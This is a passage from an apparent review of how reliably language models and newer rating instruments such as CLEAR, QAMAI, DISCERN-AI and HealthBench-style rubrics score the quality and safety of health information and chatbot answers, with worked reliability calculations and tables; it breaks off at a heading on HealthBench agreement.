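The models' scores showed weak to moderate agreement with the human scores. All three models overrated pages that people had scored low and underrated pages that people had scored high. The combined prompt improved agreement modestly, particularly for o3, which did better throughout than GPT-5.2 despite being the older model.

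The models were also inconsistent. Blackman and colleagues repeated the scoring ten times on nine of the pages. The highest and lowest totals for the same page differed by 17.5 points on average and by as much as 43, which is two-thirds of DISCERN's range. A difference of 17.5 points can move a page from "poor" to "good" in the usual bands.

The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed scores are expected to differ by about 3.1 standard deviations, so an average gap of 17.5 points implies that a single run typically differed from the model's average for that page by about 5.7 points. A single surgeon's typical error in the knee pain study was similar, at 4 to 6.5 points. But the surgeons' figure includes their disagreements with each other about particular answers, while the model's figure excludes errors it makes on every run.

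Blackman and colleagues concluded that the models were not reliable enough for automated DISCERN scoring. However, some of the disagreement between the models and the human raters may have arisen because the human scores came from separate studies, whose raters may have had different standards. If they did, even a perfect rater could not have matched all the scores.

*Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* avoided that problem by having the same three people rate all 75 diabetes websites. Their rankings correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.92, but ChatGPT's correlated with their average at only 0.20. ChatGPT also scored the websites much higher, averaging 58.5 against the raters' 42.6. Subtracting 16 points from each ChatGPT score would correct the average but wouldn't improve the ranking.

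The prompt may have contributed, because it gave ChatGPT only a web address and asked for a total out of 80. *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* used a more careful prompt to score videos about immunotherapy. That prompt set out the scoring rules, had each model restate them before scoring, and told the models to use only the transcript.

### Why scores move towards the middle

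Blackman and colleagues say the compression is to be expected when predicting noisy, subjective scores. Suppose someone has to guess the DISCERN total that a human gave a page, and wants the guesses to be as close as possible on average. With no information about the page, the best guess is the average for all pages. Knowing something about the page moves the best guess only part of the way from that average toward the human's score.

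If the best possible guesses have a correlation of *c* with the human scores, and the two are related in a straight line, then for pages with a given human score:

average guess = overall average + *c*² × (human score − overall average)

With an overall average of 50 and a correlation of 0.6 between the model's guesses and human scores, pages that people scored at 70 get an average guess of 57, and pages they scored at 30 get 43. Stretching the guesses to match the human range would make them less accurate, because pages with a guess of 57 have an average human score of 57.

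Noise in the human scores causes compression even when the other rater is perfect. Pages with unusually high scores probably had somewhat generous raters, and pages with unusually low scores probably had harsh ones. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.65, the true quality of pages scored at 70 averages only 63. A model that measured quality perfectly would give those pages 63 on average and seem to mark good pages down.

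This explanation fits *AutoDiscern* better than ChatGPT, because only *AutoDiscern* learned directly from DISCERN marks. ChatGPT might instead avoid giving 1s and 5s. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by grouping pages by the model's score. If the model's scores are good estimates from limited information, the average human score in each group should be about the same as the model's. If the model is avoiding extreme marks, the human averages should be further from the middle of the scale, and stretching the model's scores would bring them closer to the human scores.

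### How unreliable scores limit the correlation

Even without compression or bias, random error limits how closely two sets of scores can agree. Let *T* be the variance in the true quality of the texts, *H* the error variance of the human scores and *M* that of the model's scores. If the errors are independent, only *T* is common to both sets, so the highest correlation to expect is:

*T* ÷ √((*T* + *H*)(*T* + *M*)) = √(human reliability × model reliability)

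The table applies this to the earlier example of varied leaflets and similar chatbot answers, in which human errors had a variance of 9. For the model, the table uses an error variance of about 32, on the assumption that its runs vary as much as in Blackman's test.

| | Varied leaflets | Similar chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in true quality | 100 | 9 |
| Human reliability | 0.92 | 0.50 |
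| Model reliability, one run | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| **Highest expected correlation** | **0.83** | **0.33** |

A model and a human rater could therefore agree well on leaflets but poorly on chatbot answers. A validation study on web pages may overestimate how well a model would grade chatbot answers.

The limit on how well a model can correlate with a human rater varies widely across published reliability figures. Önal and Temiz Bekce's lung cancer study reported an ICC of 0.365 for modified DISCERN. If that figure is for a single rater, even a model with no random error could not be expected to correlate with that rater above 0.60. Zhong and colleagues reported a DISCERN reliability of 0.94, which would put the limit at 0.97. A correlation of 0.5 would be respectable in the first case but poor in the second. In the diabetes study, the human raters agreed so closely that noise in their scores cannot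 explain ChatGPT's result of 0.20.

The observed correlation can exceed the limit if the errors are not independent. If a human and a model both gave too much credit to fluent writing, for example, they would agree partly because they made the same mistake.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

A model's score for a page differs from the page's true quality because of random variation between runs and because of bias, meaning any difference that is present in every run. As with human raters, averaging reduces the random variation but not the bias. Suppose a page deserves 35 and a model's scores for it vary around 47. The average of ten runs will usually be within about 4 points of 47, and the average of a thousand will be even closer to 47, which is 12 points too high.

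Blackman and colleagues found that averaging runs did not improve agreement with the human scores. This suggests that bias was the bigger problem, but the study had too few pages to confirm it. Based on the figures for varied leaflets above, averaging ten runs should raise a correlation of 0.50 only to about 0.57, an improvement too small to detect with nine pages.

Making a model's scores more repeatable does not necessarily bring them closer to human scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about an AI dental hygiene coach, cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families tracked human ratings better than a single large model did. Averaging scores across models can reduce bias where the models' biases differ,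 but any bias they share will remain.

The choice of model can affect scores more than the text being rated. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, created 880 raters by combining 11 open models with different prompts and scoring choices. Each rater applied a standard eight-item depression questionnaire to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Rating depression from an interview is a different task from applying DISCERN, but if model choice had a similar effect on DISCERN scores, two teams using different models could not safely compare their results, and replacing one model with another would be a new source of scoring drift.

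### More favourable results

Results were better in *Agreement between artificial intelligence and expert evaluation* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4 scored the transcripts of 200 asthma videos. Its scores correlated with two experts' consensus at 0.55 on the GQS and 0.49 on modified DISCERN. The experts' first ratings correlated with each other at only 0.37 and 0.43.

That doesn't make GPT-4 a better rater than the experts, because a consensus is normally less noisy than one person's ratings. But it does mean the correlations are better than they look. The ICCs for one expert were 0.32 and 0.34, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of two would have a reliability of about 0.5. Even a model without random error could then be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.7. GPT-4's scores for individual videos still differed widely from the consensus. On the five-point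 GQS, they could be anywhere from 1.8 points below it to 2.3 points above it for 95% of videos.

*Evaluating the Quality of Health Information* reports closer agreement between chatbot and human scores for videos by people without medical training. ChatGPT's DISCERN scores explained 55.6% of the variance in human scores and Copilot's explained 47.2%, equivalent to correlations of about 0.75 and 0.69.

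Models have come closest to human raters when researchers asked for a few well-defined judgements instead of a DISCERN total. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* had a model sort answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories that physicians had also used. The two agreed on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.852, and the model was neither more lenient nor stricter overall. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, on questions about eye conditions, reports kappa for a model and two doctors:

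| Raters | Accuracy | Empathy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and senior ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Model and trainee | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Senior ophthalmologist and trainee | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The model agreed with each doctor more closely than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less closely on completeness. That is a bad sign for using a model to apply DISCERN, since many of DISCERN's questions are about whether a text leaves something out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether a model can match a clinician's judgement of completeness.

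Results also vary between items within a single instrument. In *Assessing the accuracy and reasoning of using ChatGPT*, ChatGPT rated health news on some of the HealthNewsReview.org criteria. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 for whether a story covered costs, but below 0.5 for benefits, conflicts of interest and quality of evidence. Raters gave its explanations 2.9 out of 3 for consistency, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that a rating is right.

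*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that language models' scores agreed moderately to strongly with experts' in many settings, but that agreement varied widely between tasks, scoring criteria and models. It recommends using models to complement expert raters, not to replace them. In practice, a model could grade every answer and people could grade a random sample, to measure how far the model's scores differ from theirs.

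### Whether models favour their own text

A model that grades chatbot answers may be grading its own work. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research in which models recognised text they had written and rated it higher. Later research linked this preference to how familiar the text was to the model, not only to whether a model from the same family had written it. Using a grader from another company may therefore not remove the bias, because chatbots often write alike. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* also lists a bias towards longer answers among the known faults of model graders, although one study it cites found no sign of this.

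Self-preference is easy to confuse with general leniency. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a model's average ratings were 0.1 to 0.5 points above those of rheumatologists on a three-point scale, but the model might have rated text written by a person just as leniently. To separate the two effects, researchers need human and model ratings of both the model's own text and text written by people. If a model scores its own answers 8 points higher than people do and other answers 5 points higher, then 5 of the 8 points are leniency and the remaining 3 may be self-preference.

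The diabetes study allows a rough version of this calculation, because ChatGPT and the human raters also scored four leaflets written by chatbots. ChatGPT rated the leaflets 17.1 points higher than people did and the websites 15.9 points higher, so nearly all of the gap for the leaflets is general leniency. The remaining 1.2 points are far too few to show a preference for AI text, especially as ChatGPT wrote only one of the four leaflets. The paper reports no significant difference between human and ChatGPT scores for the leaflets (p = 0.13), but with only four leaflets, the test it used could not have given a significant result, however large the difference.

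## What do the instruments rewritten for AI answers change?

Even a perfect rater, human or model, cannot use DISCERN to mark an answer down for being false. Since 2023, researchers have written several instruments for AI answers, and half of those below include a direct question about accuracy. They also omit many of the items that suit leaflets better than chatbots.

| Instrument | Based on | Items | Covers accuracy? | First tested on |
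|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR (2023) | A review of older tools | 5 | Yes | 8 invented statements, then 20 chatbot answers |
| QAMAI (2024) | Modified DISCERN | 6 | Yes | 30 answers on head and neck surgery |
| DISCERN-AI (2024) | DISCERN | 6 | No | Answers on breast and bowel cancer |
| PEMAT-AI (2024) | PEMAT | 11 | No | Answers on breast and bowel cancer |
| NLAT-AI (2024) | None | 5 | Yes | 8 answers on prostate cancer |
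| REF-AI (2024) | None | 3 | Only for references | Answers on breast and bowel cancer |

### CLEAR

*Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2023) introduced CLEAR. Its five items cover whether the content is sufficient, accurate, evidence-based, easy to understand and free from irrelevant information. Raters score each item from 1 to 5, for a total of 5 to 25.

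CLEAR has no separate questions on dates, risks or alternative treatments. Its question on sufficiency has to cover all of these, and raters decide for themselves what a sufficient answer would contain. A text without sources gets a 1 on DISCERN's Question 4, but raters can give it full marks on CLEAR's evidence question if they believe the evidence supports its claims. In the pilot, a one-sentence statement about childhood vaccination cited no sources and still averaged 4.2 out of 5 for evidence.

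The pilot raters were 32 nurses, doctors, pharmacists and laboratory staff who knew the researchers. They rated eight short statements that the researchers had written, some accurate and some deliberately bad. This tested CLEAR's validity, because the researchers knew in advance which statements should score well. CLEAR passed, with an average of 20.6 for the vaccination statement and 6.0 for one claiming that smoking is harmless. But any health professional would spot the error about smoking, and a chatbot's mistakes are usually harder to see.

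The raters also had trouble judging the five questions separately. The smoking statement averaged only 1.4 for clarity and 1.3 for relevance, although it is easy to understand and entirely about smoking. It is also false, and raters who saw this seem to have marked it down on everything, a tendency psychologists call a halo effect. The pilot's main statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures how closely the scores on an instrument's items rise and fall together. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 across the statements. A high alpha is usually a good sign, but it can also mean that raters answered all five questions from one overall opinion of the statement.

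Two of the researchers then used the final version to rate four chatbots' answers to five questions. Kappa was 0.875 for ChatGPT-3.5, 0.780 for ChatGPT-4, 0.749 for Google Bard and only 0.348 for Microsoft Bing. The low figure for Bing does not mean that the raters disagreed more about its answers. The published average marks allow the agreement to be worked out:

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Microsoft Bing |
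|---|---|---|
| Identical marks | 23 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 36% | 82% |
| **Kappa** | **0.875** | **0.348** |

Both raters gave Bing a 5 on 21 of the 25 marks, so the agreement expected by chance was very high. The difference between 0.875 and 0.348 comes from one extra disagreement and a narrower range of marks.

An independent team has since found good agreement between raters using CLEAR. In *The use of different artificial intelligence-powered chatbots to answer questions*, an October 2026 study of dental implants, two specialists practised on 40 answers and discussed their disagreements before the main rating. Kappa for the five items ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, and the ICC for the total score was 0.88.

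The score bands have less support. Sallam and colleagues divided the scale "arbitrarily" into "poor" (5–11), "average" (12–18) and "very good" (19–25). *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline* repeats the bands and the word "arbitrarily". The bands also leave gaps, because averaging two raters' scores can produce half points. ChatGPT-3.5's answer on whether kissing can transmit AIDS scored 11.5, which falls between "poor" and "average".

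Sallam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare CLEAR with any established instrument. A later review, *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine*, also lists this as a limitation.

### QAMAI

Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool*, ran a much larger test. They started from modified DISCERN, which they considered unsuitable for AI because it includes the author's board certification and reputation. The common five-question version has no such items, so they may have had another version in mind.

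An eight-person panel, which included surgeons, an AI engineer and a patient representative, chose QAMAI's six items: accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources and usefulness. Raters score each item from 1 to 5, for a total of 6 to 30. QAMAI keeps modified DISCERN's item on sources and includes uncertainty under completeness, but it has no separate items for aims, balance or further information.

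In May 2023, a researcher put 30 questions about head and neck surgery to ChatGPT-4. Some were patients' questions, and others were theoretical or described a clinical case. The prompt told ChatGPT to act as a surgeon, answer as exhaustively as possible and cite its sources. Few patients would give those instructions. Twenty-seven surgeons from 25 centres rated the answers and rated them again ten days later.

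**Factor analysis** looks for a few underlying qualities that could explain why marks on different items are correlated. In QAMAI, a single factor explained 51.1% of the variance, and alpha was 0.837. Each item's loading is its correlation with that factor. Usefulness had the highest loading, 0.856, and sources the lowest, 0.449. Squaring a loading gives the share of the item's variance that the factor explains, which is 73% for usefulness but only 20% for sources. Vaira and colleagues suggest that the loading for sources was low because ChatGPT often gave a correct answer with invented references. In their data, 30.6% of the references did not exist.

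They present the factor analysis as evidence of construct validity. It shows that scores on the items are correlated, but they would also be correlated if raters let their overall impression of an answer influence every score (a halo effect). Nobody checked the surgeons' accuracy marks against an independent list of errors, and no patients rated the answers.

**Agreement between raters** looks almost perfect at first, with an ICC of 0.983. But the paper describes this as an "average" ICC, so it applies to the mean score of all 27 surgeons. The paper also gives an F statistic of 68.3, which compares the variation between answers with the leftover error. For *k* raters, the ICC for one rater is:

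(*F* − 1) ÷ (*F* + *k* − 1) = 67.3 ÷ 94.3 = 0.71

Converting 0.983 with the Spearman–Brown formula instead gives 0.68 for a single surgeon. The paper classes an ICC of 0.5 to 0.75 as "moderate", so its description of QAMAI's reliability as "excellent" does not apply to a surgeon working alone. With two surgeons, a more typical number in chatbot studies, the ICC would be about 0.82.

That is still a respectable result, because a large panel does not guarantee a high ICC. In *Anesthesiologists’ Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, 26 anaesthesiologists rated answers to patients' questions about surgery. The ICCs of their average marks were only 0.59 to 0.66, equivalent to 0.05 to 0.07 for one rater. QAMAI's items may be easier to apply, or its 30 answers may have differed more in quality.

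The correlation between the surgeons' first and second ratings, made ten days apart, was 0.876. They ranked the answers similarly both times, although some may have remembered their earlier marks. They could have become more lenient without lowering the correlation.

*Validation of the QAMAI tool in Italian* (Vaira, De Riu and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation with 18 researchers and 24 answers, again about head and neck surgery. Alpha was 0.850, the correlation between repeated ratings was 0.887, and the ICC was 0.750. The abstract does not specify whether this ICC is for one rater or for the average of all 18. One rater is more plausible, because the figure would then be close to the estimate for the English version, whereas an average of 0.750 would imply an ICC of only 0.14 for one rater.

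### QAMAI outside surgery

Both QAMAI validation studies covered only head and neck surgery, but by late 2026 researchers were using the instrument for many other subjects. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, a November 2026 study of chatbot answers about bruised lungs, describes it as "a validated instrument".

These newer studies at least provide independent evidence of agreement between raters. The table compares QAMAI's ICCs with those of other instruments when the same raters scored the same answers. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis* concerns a childhood disease of the blood vessels, and *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) concerns a hip disease.

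| Topic | QAMAI | DISCERN | EQIP | GQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vasculitis | 0.95 | 0.84 (modified version) | – | 0.82 |
| Oesophageal cancer | 0.85 | 0.85 (modified version) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Hip disease | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The vasculitis and hip disease figures are for one rater. *Can artificial intelligence manage malnutrition?*, a study of nutrition in older people, reports an ICC of 0.84 for three geriatricians using QAMAI but does not state the kind of ICC. QAMAI had the highest agreement of any instrument in one study and the lowest in another, so rewriting the items for AI has not clearly made them easier to apply.

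The hip disease study also suggests that QAMAI may not distinguish well between today's best chatbots. Cao and colleagues put 36 questions in English and Chinese to six leading models, including ChatGPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. In Chinese, every model had a median QAMAI score of 26 out of 30, and the totals did not differ significantly (p = 0.395). The models' DISCERN medians for the same answers ranged from 51 to 64.5. The models differed on QAMAI's item about sources, but the total scores did not reflect this. An instrument has a **ceiling effect** when nearly all answers score close to the maximum, the reverse of the floor effect in the JAMA benchmarks. The narrow range of scores may also have lowered QAMAI's ICC.

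QAMAI scores generally rose and fell with scores on the older instruments, except for EQIP in Chinese, where the correlation was not significant. In English, none of the quality scores was significantly associated with hallucinations. This is weak evidence against the scores, because the raters found hallucinations in only four of the 216 English answers.

### Four tools for prostate cancer answers

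*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool* (Gibson, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) used separate instruments for separate qualities. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4 eight questions about prostate cancer, using a new account for each and requesting references. Four reviewers rated the answers with the original GQS and shortened versions of DISCERN and PEMAT, and seven urologists rated the same answers on a new form.

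**DISCERN-AI** has a three-point scale. The paper mentions seven questions, numbers 3 to 9 of the original, but its score bands run from 6 to 18, which fits six items. A later paper, *Evaluation of the performance of large language models* (Dastani, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026), probably explains the difference, as it lists six items that match DISCERN's Questions 3 to 8, followed by an overall rating. If so, DISCERN-AI drops the questions about aims, which solves the problem of aims set by the user, but it also drops every question about treatments.

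Half of the remaining items cover sources, dates and further reading. An answer that lacks all three but is otherwise perfect scores 12, which is "fair". Adding a list of dated links can raise it to 18, which is "excellent". Those items make up three of the 16 on the full instrument, so scores on the shorter version depend even more on whether a product displays links. The bands also overlap, so scores of 8 and 9 count as both "poor" and "fair".

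**PEMAT-AI** keeps 8 of PEMAT's 17 understandability items and 3 of its 7 actionability items, to suit text-only answers. Gibson and colleagues also keep the 70% pass mark, which PEMAT's developers chose for the full instrument without evidence.

**NLAT-AI** (Natural Language Assessment Tool for AI) asks experts to rate accuracy, safety, appropriateness, actionability and effectiveness from 1 to 5.

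**REF-AI** is the only one of the four instruments that has raters look up the references. They check whether each reference exists, whether it supports the answer and what kind of institution published it.

The evidence that DISCERN-AI, PEMAT-AI, the GQS and REF-AI are reliable is an alpha of 0.81 to 0.85 on trial answers about breast and bowel cancer. The GQS has only one item, so its alpha cannot measure whether items are consistent with each other. It presumably measures agreement among the four reviewers. If so, an alpha of 0.85 is the reliability of their average score, and the reliability of one reviewer's score is about 0.59.

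The scores for the eight prostate cancer answers were:

| Question | PEMAT-AI (%) | DISCERN-AI (6–18) | GQS (1–5) | NLAT-AI accuracy (1–5) | NLAT-AI safety (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 79 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Risk factors | 86 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Survival | 67 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Diagnosis | 85 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Screening | 75 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
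| Treatment | 79 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Sexual function | 85 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Bladder function | 80 | 13.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

Every reviewer gave the answer on survival a perfect GQS score, but it was the only answer to fail PEMAT-AI and tied for the lowest accuracy score. One urologist objected that it overestimated survival for cancer confined to the prostate, and another that it did not explain "relative survival". A third wrote that they would tell their own patients the same thing.

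The answer on screening had the highest DISCERN-AI score and was the only one rated "excellent". But urologists complained that it was one-sided because it relied on a group opposed to screening. DISCERN-AI has an item on balance, but a reviewer who does not know the debate can easily miss this bias.

Across the eight answers, GQS scores correlated at −0.43 with the urologists' accuracy marks and −0.79 with their safety marks. Eight answers with such similar scores can't show that better-looking answers are less safe, but the negative correlations are a reason not to use the GQS in place of an expert's check.

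The REF-AI assessment found that two of the 30 references did not exist, which the other tools did not detect. One was in the answer on sexual function and the other in the answer on bladder function. Both answers scored 13.7 on DISCERN-AI, the same as the answers on symptoms and diagnosis, whose references were all real. But REF-AI's scores were not fully reliable either, because the answer on sexual function still got full marks for having real references.

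Later studies have produced both conflicting and consistent rankings. Dastani and colleagues had one neurologist assess four chatbots' answers about multiple sclerosis:

| Chatbot | DISCERN-AI (1–3) | NLAT-AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Copilot | 2.43 | 3.44 |
| ChatGPT | 1.71 | 3.20 |
| Grok | 1.57 | 4.20 |

Grok came last on DISCERN-AI but second on NLAT-AI. Copilot overtook it on DISCERN-AI mainly by showing sources and dates. Grok's published average is also slightly wrong, since its marks on the individual items are identical to ChatGPT's and the two averages should match. Only one person rated the answers, so there is no way to tell how much either ranking reflects that person's preferences.

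By contrast, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening*, found that DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4o on DISCERN-AI, NLAT-AI, PEMAT-AI and the GQS. The difference on PEMAT-AI was tiny (90.6% against 90.0%). Their published ICC of 0.685 is for a separate set of criteria for conversations, so it does not measure how closely the raters agreed on these four instruments.

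### QUEST and a form for patients

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, looked for common ground across the field. They reviewed 142 studies in which people had rated medical text from language models, and sorted the qualities rated into 17 dimensions under five headings:

- **Quality of information:** accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, and usefulness
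- **Understanding and reasoning:** understanding the question, and logical reasoning
- **Expression style and persona:** clarity and empathy
- **Safety and harm:** bias, harm, awareness of the model's own limits, and fabrication, falsification or plagiarism
- **Trust and confidence:** trust and satisfaction

The dimensions' initials spell QUEST. Some of them have no equivalent in instruments for leaflets. Consistency, for example, means giving equally good answers when someone repeats or rephrases a question, an issue that does not arise with printed text.

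QUEST is a proposal for what researchers should measure, with definitions and sample questions from earlier studies. It has no fixed items or scoring rule, so two teams could both follow it and produce scores that can't be compared. For instance, one sample question about harm has a yes-or-no answer, while other studies rated harm on a scale. QUEST is mainly useful as a checklist for choosing instruments. QAMAI covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and usefulness but has no item on harm, bias or consistency.

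Experts rate the answers in most of this research. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of the Patient–Artificial Intelligence Rating Instrument* (Rodman, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a form for patients to rate their own past conversations with chatbots. The form has 12 items on communication and engagement, plus a separate question about harm. Patients rate the whole conversation, so each reply isn't treated as a leaflet.

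The first test had only 46 ratings from 14 people, one of whom gave 17 of them. Alpha was 0.88 and the average score was 4.43 out of 5. Patients reported no harm in 44 of the 46 ratings, and the harm item was almost unrelated to the total (r = 0.09). A patient can judge whether a chatbot seemed to listen and explained things clearly, but may never find out that its advice was wrong, so the form could supplement an accuracy check but not replace it.

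### Better fit, less evidence

The greatest improvement in CLEAR, QAMAI and NLAT-AI is that raters can mark an answer down for being wrong. DISCERN was meant for readers without specialist knowledge, but raters who judge accuracy need to know the subject or have a reliable reference. The diabetes study that used CLEAR gave its six specialists a Chinese guideline as the standard, which is safer than relying on memory.

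An instrument that asks about accuracy can still give an inaccurate answer a high total. A QAMAI rater might give the invented kidney stone answer 5 for accuracy, clarity and relevance, 4 for completeness and usefulness, and 1 for sources, a total of 24. If the answer also claimed that stones usually come out without treatment whatever their size, the rater might lower accuracy to 2, and the total would fall to 21. But if that false version came with good references, its mark for sources could rise to 5 and its total to 25, one point more than the accurate version. CLEAR has the same weakness. An answer with 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else totals 21, which is "very good". A halo effect may prevent some of these results in practice, but an instrument should not depend on one. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting accuracy separately or setting a minimum mark for it.

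Broad items also make raters decide more for themselves. DISCERN lists what a full account of treatment should contain, while raters using QAMAI and CLEAR judge only whether the answer is complete or sufficient. Judging omissions is difficult even for specialists. When the researchers in the vasculitis study revised their records of which answers lacked important information, they changed 27 of the 96 judgements, adding an omission for 15 answers and removing one for 12.

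Much of the evidence for the original instruments doesn't apply to the shortened versions. For example, the actionability scores that did well in PEMAT's consumer test came from seven items, while PEMAT-AI has three. Gibson and colleagues say the validity of their tools needs further testing, but Dastani's and Wu's teams describe the tools as validated. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession* is more careful and calls its five-item version of Brief DISCERN specific to that study.

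The new instruments also make it harder to compare chatbot answers with older material. Gibson and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's answers may be better than many web pages about prostate cancer, because most of the answers scored "good" on DISCERN-AI while only 11.1% of pages in an earlier study were "excellent" on DISCERN. They acknowledge that the methods differ, but the two results also use different labels and items. A fair comparison would need the same raters to apply one instrument to both the web pages and the chatbot answers. Researchers who adopt a new instrument can still compare their results with earlier work if they also use an old one, as Cao and colleagues did with QAMAI and DISCERN.

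## How do the harm rubrics in current AI evaluations work, and how well are they tested?

NLAT-AI has one item on safety, and CLEAR and QAMAI have none. Researchers who test AI models for safety usually write a harm rubric, a set of criteria for judging whether an answer could injure someone who acts on it. Some use one general scale for every answer, while others write separate criteria for each conversation or ask experts how dangerous each possible piece of advice would be.

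Most of these rubrics were written for a single evaluation, but some have been tested. OpenAI collected more than 60,000 judgements from physicians to check the grading of its HealthBench test, whereas the JAMA benchmarks, which were built for patient information, were published without any reliability data.

### One scale for every answer

Google researchers used a general scale in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which introduced the medical language model Med-PaLM. Raters judged how serious any harm from an answer could be and how likely it was, for answers from Med-PaLM, clinicians, and Flan-PaLM, the general model behind Med-PaLM.

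| Raters' judgement | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could lead to harm | 29.6% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Likely to cause harm | 19.4% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

A general scale needs no preparation for each question, and its percentages are easy to understand. It also separates harm from error. Raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, more than in Flan-PaLM's, so they must have considered at least two-thirds of the faulty answers harmless. But raters have to decide for themselves what would be harmful in each case.

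*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) applied the same harm questions to Med-PaLM 2, Med-PaLM's successor, and added a direct comparison. Physicians saw an answer from Med-PaLM 2 beside one from another physician and chose the one that could do greater harm. They chose the physician's answer 41.8% of the time and Med-PaLM 2's 6.4% of the time, and called the rest a tie. Comparing answers in pairs can reveal small differences, but it doesn't show whether either answer was dangerous. For example, raters could choose a physician's answer as more harmful because it left out a minor warning.

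Many clinical studies of chatbots have no harm scale. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review in which 68% of studies did not consider patient safety. Studies that do consider it word their questions differently, as the studies behind QUEST did. Raters may also agree poorly on such one-off scales, as they did on patient safety in the back surgery study.

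Some newer scales are more specific or use models as raters. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, scores harm by omission from 0 to 4 on 60 scenarios. GPT-5.2 got the worst possible score on one scenario about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, while four of the other five models scored 1. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses a panel of language models, which produced 99,715 scores for 2,849 answers.

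The *No-Harm-Jury* paper also cites a reason for caution about such panels. In earlier research, different models' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). If that is the reliability of one model's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of a ten-model average at only about 0.30.

### Criteria for each conversation

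OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has a separate checklist for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a UK government collection, lists 39% of the criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy and 16% under context, such as asking for missing information. The rest concern communication and following instructions.

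Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward content that a good answer should have, and negative points penalise errors and dangerous advice. A model grader reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, then decides whether the answer meets the criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a version adapted for Japan, give the formula:

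score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

A model's overall result is its average score across conversations, with a negative average counted as 0. The next table applies the formula to the invented kidney stone answer, using invented criteria. The false version contains the wrong claim about large stones.

| Criterion | Points | Original answer | False version |
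|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user when to go to hospital straight away | +9 | met | met |
| Describes at least two treatments | +6 | met | met |
| Names people who should avoid ibuprofen | +5 | not met | not met |
| Advises drinking plenty of fluids | +4 | not met | not met |
| Claims that stones of any size usually pass untreated | −8 | not met | met |
| **Score** | | **15 ÷ 24 = 0.63** | **7 ÷ 24 = 0.29** |

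The penalty works here only because someone anticipated the error. Without the last criterion, both versions would score 0.63. Useful content elsewhere in an answer can also offset a dangerous claim. If the false version also covered fluids and ibuprofen, it would score 16 ÷ 24, or 0.67, more than the original.

*ClinConsensus* describes this scoring as "compensatory" and instead uses a threshold for how much of a case's checklist an answer covers. It has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, keeps the points but penalizes safety failures heavily, deducting 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for failing a formatting criterion.

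### Agreement on HealthBench

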